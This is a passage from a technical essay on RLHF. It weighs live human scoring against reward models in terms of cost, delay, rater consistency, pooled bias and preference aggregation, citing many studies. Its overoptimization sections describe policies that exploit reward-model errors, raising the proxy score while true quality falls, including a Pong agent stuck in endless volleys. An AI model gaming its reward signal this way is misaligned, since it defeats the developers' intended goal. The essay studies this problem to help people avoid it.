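If the illustrative run used the same nine machines, with eight GPUs each, and 500 people replaced the reward model, the 72 GPUs would stand idle for 137 hours, or 9,800 GPU-hours. That idle time would cost about $29,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, while the raters would cost $495,000 even at the minimum wage that Christiano's group used. On a cluster of more than about 1,200 GPUs, an idle hour would cost more than an hour of 500 people's time at that wage.

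*Asynchronous* training removes much of the idle time. Usually, one group of GPUs generates rollouts continuously while another updates the policy with whichever rollouts have finished. *GLM-5* (2026) reports adopting this design for agent tasks because uneven rollout times had left GPUs idle. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that a variant in which both jobs share the same GPUs runs about twice as fast as synchronous training. The framework in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) computes each rollout's reward separately on a remote worker, without waiting for the rest of the batch, a design that would also allow a person to give the reward.

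With asynchronous training, some rollouts come from an older version of the policy, so the data is no longer strictly on-policy. Frameworks therefore limit how old a rollout may be, which *PEARL* (2026) calls "bounded staleness". Khatri and colleagues also correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. They cap the weight so that no single token dominates. In their experiments, a lag of up to eight updates worked best. *Nemotron-Cascade*, by contrast, used only rollouts from the current policy, for stability and accuracy.

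Asynchrony would help with live human scores, but only up to a point. If the hardware could complete an update every three minutes, a limit of eight updates would leave up to 24 minutes for generating a rollout and judging it, which is enough for a judgment that takes one minute or even ten.

Raters also have to keep up with the number of rollouts. If each judgment takes a minute, 500 people need about 8 minutes to score a batch of 4,096 rollouts, whatever their schedule. Scoring a batch that size every three minutes, in time for each update, would take nearly 1,400 raters.

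A reward model lets the policy train without waiting for raters to answer. In Christiano and colleagues' system, three processes ran at the same time: one trained the policy on the current reward model's scores, one collected comparisons, and one refitted the reward model as comparisons came in. However, the group attributes irregular progress on one robot task to a contractor who departed from the usual labeling schedule, and suspects that uneven labeling also hurt results on the Atari games.

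### Using the same judgments again

The example so far counts one run, but developers rarely do only one. Khatri and colleagues' study used over 400,000 GPU-hours, and its largest single run used 100,000. At least three-quarters of the computing therefore went into other runs, which compared loss functions, batch sizes and other settings. Khatri and colleagues also ran the final recipe three times to see how much the outcome varied by chance.

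If people scored outputs live during training, each of these runs would need its own judgments, because each policy produces different outputs. Twenty runs of the illustrative example would take 1.4 million hours of judging. With a reward model, all twenty runs could share the same 833 hours of judging, an average of about 42 hours per run.

*Nemotron-Cascade* trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, about 46,000 of them annotated by people. The reward model then scored rollouts in the RLHF training of three models, for 800 to 900 updates each. For two of those models, it also supplied part of the reward in a later stage of instruction-following training, for about 1,700 more updates. Even at the smaller of the two batch sizes, this adds up to over 4 million scores, close to the total in the illustrative example.

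The organization training a model doesn't have to collect the human judgments itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* took its human-annotated pairs from public datasets, and *Rufus-Air* used another group's published reward model and commissioned no new annotation.

The *Rufus-Air* team also used the reward model before the RLHF stage, when it scored about 318,000 existing responses to compare possible sources of prompts. That is nearly three times as many scores as the released run needed.

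The reward model is also used for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system generates several responses to a request and returns the one with the highest score. With 16 candidates per request, 1,000 requests need 16,000 scores. A person spending a minute on each would need about 267 hours, while users waited for their answers.

A reward model can also track a policy's progress. *Rufus-Air* reports its reward model's score on a separate set of prompts every five updates. This takes little compute, but it can't reveal the reward model's mistakes, since a policy that exploits them also gets a high score. For the final evaluation, the team used a different AI judge, which compared the model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. After the RLHF stage, the win rate rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

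Reuse works best when the new task resembles the old one. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate a human overseer in Pong. The classifier also protected agents of other designs, and even blocked every attempt by an agent trained to seek out the forbidden area.

Language-model developers report narrower limits on which prompts a reward model can score reliably. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or made it collapse, and that leaving mathematics prompts in the mix lowered the score on a mathematics test by 2%. *Rufus-Air* excluded instruction-following and agent prompts because its reward model could not score them reliably. Judgments can also go out of date within a run, as Christiano's group found when they collected all their labels at the start. Counting the 833 hours only once for twenty runs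 is therefore fair only if the runs stay within the range that the comparisons cover. Otherwise, people have to spend some of the saved time on new labels.

### Small runs and long reviews

A reward model may not save labor when a run is small. Suppose fitting one takes 50,000 comparisons, and each comparison takes twice as long as a single rating. The comparisons then take as much labor as 100,000 live ratings, which is enough for 24 updates of 4,096 rollouts each. A developer who plans a single shorter run and has no existing reward model to use would save labor by asking people directly.

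The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* is close to this threshold. Its roughly 111,000 scores would take people 1,900 hours at a minute each, compared with 1,700 hours for 50,000 comparisons at two minutes each. With 500 raters, training would pause for less than 8 minutes at each of the 29 updates, or under four hours in total. Live judging would have been feasible for that run. But the team also tried other sets of prompts before settling on one, and each additional run of similar length would have taken another 1,900 hours of rating.

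The image-model experiment by McAllister and colleagues took four hours of human judging, far below the threshold. Labor also isn't an obstacle when users react to outputs while using a product, because those reactions require no extra work.

Agents that work for a long time on one task are at the other extreme. In *Rufus-Air*, the stage that trained the model to search the web scored 512 rollouts per step for 40 steps, or about 20,000 in all. Each rollout was between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens long. At the reading speed assumed above, a person would need between one and a half and five hours to check a whole rollout. Checking every rollout in the stage would take 32,000 to 107,000 hours, about as much labor as the 4.1 million short reviews in the illustrative example. People who can judge such work are also likely to be scarcer and better paid than ordinary annotators.

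The delay is worse, because adding reviewers doesn't shorten a review. If a review takes two hours, every synchronous update waits at least two hours, even with 512 experts ready to start at once, so the 40 steps would take at least 80 hours. Asynchronous training wouldn't solve this. At three minutes per update, the policy would be 40 updates further on by the time a score arrived, five times the lag that worked best for Khatri's group.

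Long reviews strengthen the argument about delay, but not necessarily the one about labor, because they lengthen the comparisons needed to train a reward model as well as the live scoring. If each rollout takes two hours to review, 50,000 comparisons of two rollouts each would take 200,000 hours, while reviewing all 20,000 rollouts live would take 41,000. A reward model saves labor here only if it can learn from far fewer comparisons or be used for many runs.

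*Rufus-Air* avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. An existing language model with 32 billion parameters compared the agent's final answer with the correct one, so nobody had to review the search that led to it. This doesn't work for tasks with no reference answer, such as designing a system or writing a long analysis. For those tasks, experts can review only a small share of the rollouts, so any model that replaces them has to learn from very few examples.

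## Whether a fitted model judges more consistently than people

A reward model saves labor and time, and it might also judge more consistently than the people it imitates. People get tired, disagree with one another and change their minds, while a frozen model does not. But "consistent" can mean three things, and a reward model guarantees only one of them.

### Three senses of consistency

*Repeatability* means that a rater gives the same answer when the same item comes up again. *Agreement* means that different raters give the same answer to the same item. *Accuracy* means that the answer reflects the judgment the developers wanted, such as which summary represents a post better rather than which is longer.

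A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. It also scores each response separately, so its preferences can't depend on which response comes first. Neither property makes the scores accurate, since a program that scored summaries by counting their words would have both and be a terrible measure of quality.

People repeat their own judgments much less consistently than a fitted model does. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

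Some ratings people give may not reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They argue that such an exchange gives people nothing to have a preference about, but the task still requires a number.

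Raters who are each consistent may still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were stable when a pair reappeared later in reverse order, but they agreed only modestly with each other. Consistent ratings can also be inaccurate. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be very consistent while measuring something the developers didn't ask for.

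Even a frozen model is repeatable only when the input is exactly the same. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three open language models compare pairs of responses. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model. When Jha changed only the answer format required of one model, 47% of its verdicts stayed the same. A reward model that scores responses separately avoids the order effect, but its design doesn't stop irrelevant formatting in a response from changing the score.

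### How often human raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. This can mislead when one answer is very common, so many studies report a chance-corrected score such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and also handles numerical ratings and missing answers. If there are two possible answers and raters use them equally often, 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.46.

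In one check reported in *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero because two people accepting items at those rates would agree just as often by chance.

Raw agreement between people comparing outputs in RLHF work has stayed between about 70% and 80% for years. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study on summarizing Reddit posts, reports that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from things one person had missed, though discussion can also make people conform. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 73% of the time, and a separate,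 unscreened group agreed 77% of the time.

Agreement is similar in newer datasets. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of responses. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

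Some published scores are much higher, partly because of how developers process the data. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 for the initial annotations to 0.706 after the vendor's quality checks, which included at least two human reviews of each annotation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons. Both papers use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences on the rating scale less than large ones, so none of these scores is comparable to the unweighted 0.43 above.

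Ties explain many of the low agreement scores. Five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.47, but in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which asked people to compare research ideas, human verdicts matched exactly 44% of the time and directly contradicted each other only 10% of the time.

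### How fitting pools noisy votes

A reward model learns from every comparison through one shared set of parameters, rather than storing a verdict for each pair. Comparisons that involve similar differences therefore affect similar parameters. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs includes one summary that leaves out the main point of the post, and raters choose the better summary 70% of the time. About 700 labels train the model to penalize the omission, and 300 train it to favor it. The model learns the penalty and could then judge every similar pair correctly, although 30% of its training labels were wrong.

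Majority voting is the simplest case of pooling. If five people judge the same pair and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

Collecting five votes per pair costs five times as much as collecting one. A reward model can pool votes across different pairs, so developers often collect just one label for each. The OpenAI summarization team did this to cover as many comparisons as possible. They also found that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them, and that excluding workers with poor agreement rates didn't help. Both results are what we would expect if pooling works, since a rater who is right 60% of the time still provides some information.

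The calculation assumes that raters err independently, so that one person's mistake on a pair doesn't make another person's more likely. A shared bias violates this assumption. Suppose that in a fifth of all pairs the worse response is longer or sounds more confident, and that raters therefore prefer it 60% of the time. If they judge 77.5% of the other pairs correctly, their overall accuracy is still 70%.

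| Raters per pair | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Overall accuracy with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Adding more votes removes raters' random errors but amplifies their shared bias toward longer or more confident responses. With enough raters, the majority chooses wrongly on every pair where that bias misleads most of them. A reward model fitted to the same votes can also learn to reward length or confidence, and more data of the same kind will strengthen that tendency.

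More sophisticated voting doesn't solve this. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) describes a method that combines raters' votes without needing any correct answers, and often does better than a simple majority. But it also assumes that raters make errors independently. If most raters share a bias, the few who don't will appear unreliable.

### Evidence on shared errors

The summarization study allows a rough test of whether labelers' errors are independent. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority answer of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and labelers' errors were independent, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. But the researchers also made errors, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and allowing for this lowers the prediction to about 79%. The small remaining gap could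 come from chance or from some pairs being harder than others. The test can't detect a bias that labelers and researchers share, because such a bias raises their agreement.

A fitted model can also have a stronger bias than its raters. In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", people made small edits that improved summaries, then a reward model and a separate group of people chose between the original and edited versions. The reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time overall, close to the human rate of 84.1%. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it 62.6% of the time and people 76.4%. The model was therefore more biased toward longer summaries than the human evaluators were, even though it learned its preferences entirely from human comparisons.

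Conflicting preference labels don't necessarily cancel out in training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format.

Inconsistent annotators can also give systematically different ratings from consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, and found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A model that treats inconsistency as random noise around a common average would therefore learn a more permissive standard than the consistent annotators applied. Whether filtering would produce a better reward model is an open question, and some of the gap may reflect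 real differences between people.

Better instructions may reduce some shared biases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned stylistic factors. But people may not notice or admit that style influenced them, so this is weak evidence that style didn't affect their judgments.

### Reward models measured against individual raters

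InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of their training labelers almost exactly as often as those labelers agreed with each other. The larger reward model in the summarization study was trained only on Reddit posts, but it agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, while labelers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

These results are sometimes taken to mean that a reward model has reached its limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its 71.4% human agreement "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the same labels. But when two people disagree, either of them could be the one who made a mistake. If each is right with probability $q$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

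$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 71.4% corresponds to $q = 0.83$, so a model that was always right would agree with a single rater 83% of the time, well above the supposed limit.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect reward model would have matched InstructGPT's labelers about 84% of the time. The actual models matched them 72.4% of the time, which made them about as accurate as one labeler. Errors in generalizing to new responses offset any benefit from pooling thousands of votes. The calculation is rough because it assumes that each pair has one right answer and that all pairs are equally difficult.

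A model can match people's average judgment well without judging better than they do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judging one aspect of emotional support agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.40, while AI judges agreed with the experts' average at a kappa of at least 0.63. The paper warns against concluding that the AI judges were better, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

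High agreement between AI judges is also weak evidence of accuracy. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with each other over 90% of the time, and in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict on 82% of comparisons, nearly twice the human rate. Models that share training data may also share mistakes, in which case combining their votes would improve accuracy less than the number of judges suggests.

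### Star ratings from eBay users

The first attempt to train a translation system on real users' ratings failed, and fitting a model to the ratings did not help. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, that eBay customers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. Half of the titles had the top rating.

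The researchers asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the translations that customers had rated. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05), but the experts also barely agreed with each other (kappa of 0.12). Customers may have been rating the product, its picture or their experience with the purchase.

The team measured the trained systems with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human reference translation. The starting system scored 28.38. Training directly on the star ratings gave 28.19. Training on the same ratings shuffled among the translations also gave 28.19, so the real ratings were no more useful than random ones.

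The researchers also fitted a reward estimator, their term for a reward model, and used its scores alongside the logged ratings. BLEU was essentially unchanged at 28.41, and a separate measure of how much editing the translations needed got worse. The estimator's scores for the system rose because it overrated translations with serious faults. The estimator always gave the same translation the same score, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with customers' ratings of other titles. When the team trained the same kind of estimator on automatic scores instead, the correlation was 0.88, so the problem was in the ratings, not the estimator's design.

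### A controlled study with 800 translations

The failure led to a smaller study with more careful raters. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had two systems each translate the same 400 sentences, taken from German translations of TED talks, into English, for a total of 800 translations. They chose pairs of similar length but different quality. Sixteen university students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs. To measure how consistently raters repeated their judgments, the researchers showed 200 of the translations twice to the first group and 100 of the pairs twice to the second.

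| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Different raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Different raters, after adjusting for each rater's habits | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Different raters, keeping only the most repeatable | 0.51 | 0.39 |

People repeated their own judgments somewhat more consistently when comparing than when rating, though the difference was not statistically significant. They agreed with each other about equally well in both tasks. Ratings had the advantage that the researchers could rescale each person's scores to correct for habitual generosity or harshness, which is impossible with comparisons. The figures in the last row depend on keeping only 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14. More recently, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports similarly low agreement, with an alpha of 0.24 for people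 choosing between research proposals.

The researchers then tried to improve a general-purpose translation system on TED talks. One method trained the system directly on the 800 logged ratings, making highly rated translations more likely. The other fitted a reward estimator to the ratings, then used REINFORCE to train the system on the estimator's scores for new translations, sampling five per sentence. For comparison, they repeated both methods with simulated ratings, which a program computed by scoring translations against human references.

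| Source of the reward | BLEU with simulated judgments | BLEU with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 800 logged ratings, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Estimator fitted to comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Estimator fitted to ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Direct reward for every new translation | 32.5 | not tested |

With human ratings, the direct method improved translations by 0.5 points and the estimator improved them by 1.1. The estimator probably didn't do better by reducing noise, because replacing the human ratings with clean, simulated ones made almost no difference to either method. The researchers had already averaged each translation's ratings across raters, which removes much of the noise before any fitting. If all 16 people rated every translation, the reliability of their average would be about 0.86 by a standard formula, even though agreement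 between individuals was only 0.28.

The estimator could score translations nobody had rated, while the direct method could only reinforce the 800 translations in the log and overfitted to them. The estimator's scores correlated only weakly with a standard measure of translation quality, at about 0.22 in absolute value. The system still learned more from these rough scores for many new translations than from careful ratings of the few in the log.

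In simulation, an estimator fitted to 800 clean ratings gained 1.2 points, while a clean reward for every new translation gained 5.5. Most of the possible improvement was lost because the estimator couldn't generalize well enough from so few examples. The figure of 32.5 is not a forecast for human feedback, because the simulated reward compared translations with references much as BLEU does. The system was therefore training on something very close to its final test.

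The estimator also learned from automatic scores, not just human ratings. To prevent overfitting, the researchers added 90,000 automatically scored translations of other text and drew 80% of the training batches from them. They report no results for an estimator trained on these scores alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the human ratings.

The more important limit is that the study never compared the estimator with people judging the same new translations during training. The estimator scored new translations as training produced them, whereas the direct method used human ratings from a fixed log of earlier systems' translations. The study therefore supports using a model when human feedback is limited to a small log, but it can't show whether the model's judgments are better than people's. Looking back on both translation studies, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence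 (2020) wrote in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that the bias an estimator might add and the noise it might remove were "yet to be quantified".

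## What is lost when a model stands in for people

Later experiments have measured some of the bias that a reward model adds, usually by training a policy against one reward model and scoring the result with a different judge. They show that a reward model with small average errors can still harm the policy, because training favors responses that the reward model overrates.

### Errors that optimization finds

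Suppose a reward model's score equals a response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero across unselected responses. If we sample 1,000 responses and keep the one with the highest score, its quality is on average 2.3 above the mean, but its error is also 2.3, so the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Selecting by true quality would have given a response 3.2 above the mean on average. The average error in the selected response grows as selection becomes stricter.

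When people rate outputs during training, their random errors mostly cancel out over many updates. But a frozen reward model repeats the same errors, and training makes the outputs that trigger them more common.

Errors like those in the previous example only slow improvement. Quality falls only if the errors favor bad outputs that training can make more likely. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), three possible responses have true qualities of 0.9 (A), 0.6 (B) and 0.4 (C). The reward model gives 60% weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that only C has, such as a confident tone, so it scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The starting policy produces C only 2% of the time, so the reward model correctly ranks 92% of the pairs of different responses that the policy produces.

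The policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the starting policy. A smaller $\beta$ therefore optimizes the reward more strongly.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
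| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward model's score rises in every row, while quality as people judge it rises and then collapses. This is *overoptimization*, which means training against a reward model so much that quality falls while the score keeps rising.

Tracing this curve with real people takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

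Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods. The best place to stop is the peak, found by setting the derivative to zero. Best-of-n sampling peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

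Larger proxy reward models and more labels both raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial policy.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar divergence with human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so this test can't detect errors that the two reward models share.

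More recent reward models have the same weakness. In PPO experiments reported in *GRAM* (2025), several strong reward models gave rising scores while a separate judge's scores began to fall early in training. The paper's own reward model showed less of this problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy on its benchmark predicts performance in best-of-n sampling well but isn't enough to predict success in RLHF, where the rest of the training setup also matters. It recommends copying the recipe of a top-ranked model instead of downloading the model.

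More labels help less than one might expect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derive an upper limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support at a KL divergence of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 50,000 to 500,000 raises it by about 10%.

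The experiments varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while $M$ itself explained only 57%. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. But they tested best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, without training a policy, and used no human labels.

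The best reply to these concerns is that output quality rises to a peak before overoptimization lowers it, so developers can stop near the peak. Some imperfect reward models don't cause a decline at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores every output too high by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the outputs that optimization makes more common.

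Finding the peak takes some human judgment, but much less than live scoring. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for outputs with unusually high scores and weak independent support, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it. Judging 500 pairs at each of ten checkpoints would take 5,000 comparisons, while the earlier example required 4.1 million live scores.

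### A judge that falls out of date

Stopping training early limits the damage, but it also limits how far the policy can improve. For the policy to improve further, the reward model has to learn about outputs that the policy wasn't yet producing when people did the first labeling.

In Christiano and colleagues' normal setup, people kept comparing clips throughout training, at a rate that halved each time the run doubled in length. To test what happens without this continued feedback, the researchers ran one experiment with all the labels collected at the beginning. They computed these labels from the game's true score, so human error played no part.

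In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The group attributes this to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. A person scoring the agent live could have given the long volleys low scores as soon as they appeared.

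The usual remedy is to collect new labels periodically and refit the reward model, as in Ziegler's summarization experiment. Bai's group called their version "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and then trained a new reward model and policy. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both Bai's group and Meta's Llama 2 team repeated the cycle roughly weekly.

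To check that the benefit didn't come simply from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies using reward models that had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model's data came entirely from early models' outputs. The other's was a mixture, with a third from policies already trained with RLHF and another third from best-of-n sampling. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Fresh labels were also harder to predict, since differences between responses get subtler as the responses improve. The group's final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the early models and 67% on those from the RLHF policies.

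Gao's formula gives a rough estimate of what retraining is worth. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Each stage gains $\frac{d}{k}\big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, so the total is

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

Retraining adds $b\,d\log k$. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the returns diminish. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

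Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model supplying the labels. After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model scored below it on the gold model, but after four rounds they stayed above it. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

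Fitting each new reward model to the labels from all rounds worked better than using only labels from the latest round. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was safer than continuing from the last version, because policies that had already exploited a reward model often failed to recover. These models were tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward model, so the number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger models.

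Old labels remain useful when only the policy has changed, but they may mislead if people's preferences have changed. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work that limits the loss from such drift by giving older comparisons exponentially less weight.

Current practice varies. The *Rufus-Air* team collected no fresh labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward model update, and *EvoRS* (2026) revises the whole reward system as the policy trains. Repeated rounds of human labeling are expensive and slow, as Chaudhari and colleagues object, but four rounds of 50,000 one-minute comparisons would take about 3,300 hours, or 5% of the 68,000 hours of live scoring in the earlier example.

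### Disagreement averaged into one score

Retraining doesn't help when people want different things. Suppose response A to a medical question is short and technical, while response B explains every term. For 60% of people, A is better by 1 point. The other 40% can't follow A, and for them B is better by 5 points. Averaged over everyone, B is better by $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$ points.

If each person picks the response they like more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. This score doesn't reflect how strongly the minority prefers B. Training then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the starting policy produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy favors A by $e^{0.41/\beta}$ to 1. This reproduces the 60–40 split at $\beta = 1$, but at InstructGPT's value of 0.02, the odds exceed 600 million to one. A real run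 stops long before reaching those odds, but it moves toward them.

Noise in people's answers can preserve some of the lost information about how strongly they prefer a response. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a 1-point preference for A picks it only 73% of the time, while someone with a 5-point preference for B almost never picks A. A's share of the votes falls to 44%, and the reward model ranks B first. Real people probably fall somewhere between following this formula and always choosing the response they prefer. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices less often when they had called one response only slightly better.

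The result can also depend on which other responses are in the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's training data, such as who is answering. It proves that standard preference learning combines people's differing answers using the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it.

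Add a third response, C, which nobody ranks first. The 60% rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. The average points are

$$A: 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2, \qquad B: 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4, \qquad C: 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

B now wins, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. If that majority falsely ranked B last, B would fall to 0.8 points and A would win with 1.2. The paper notes more generally that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

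The paper's remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. For response A, the distribution would have one peak at a high score, for people who find it convenient, and another at a much lower score, for people who can't follow it. A developer could then avoid responses that a large minority finds useless, or ask the user which kind of answer they want. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context and made the models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training).

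Live scoring also averages people's preferences. If randomly chosen people approve or reject each rollout, REINFORCE follows the average approval rate, so a 60% majority outvotes a 40% minority. Live feedback preserves the difference between the groups only if the policy has some information about the person who will judge its answer, and a reward model could use the same information. Averaging therefore results mostly from reducing many people's judgments to one score, whether a model or a crowd produces it.

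### Questions, abstentions and reasons

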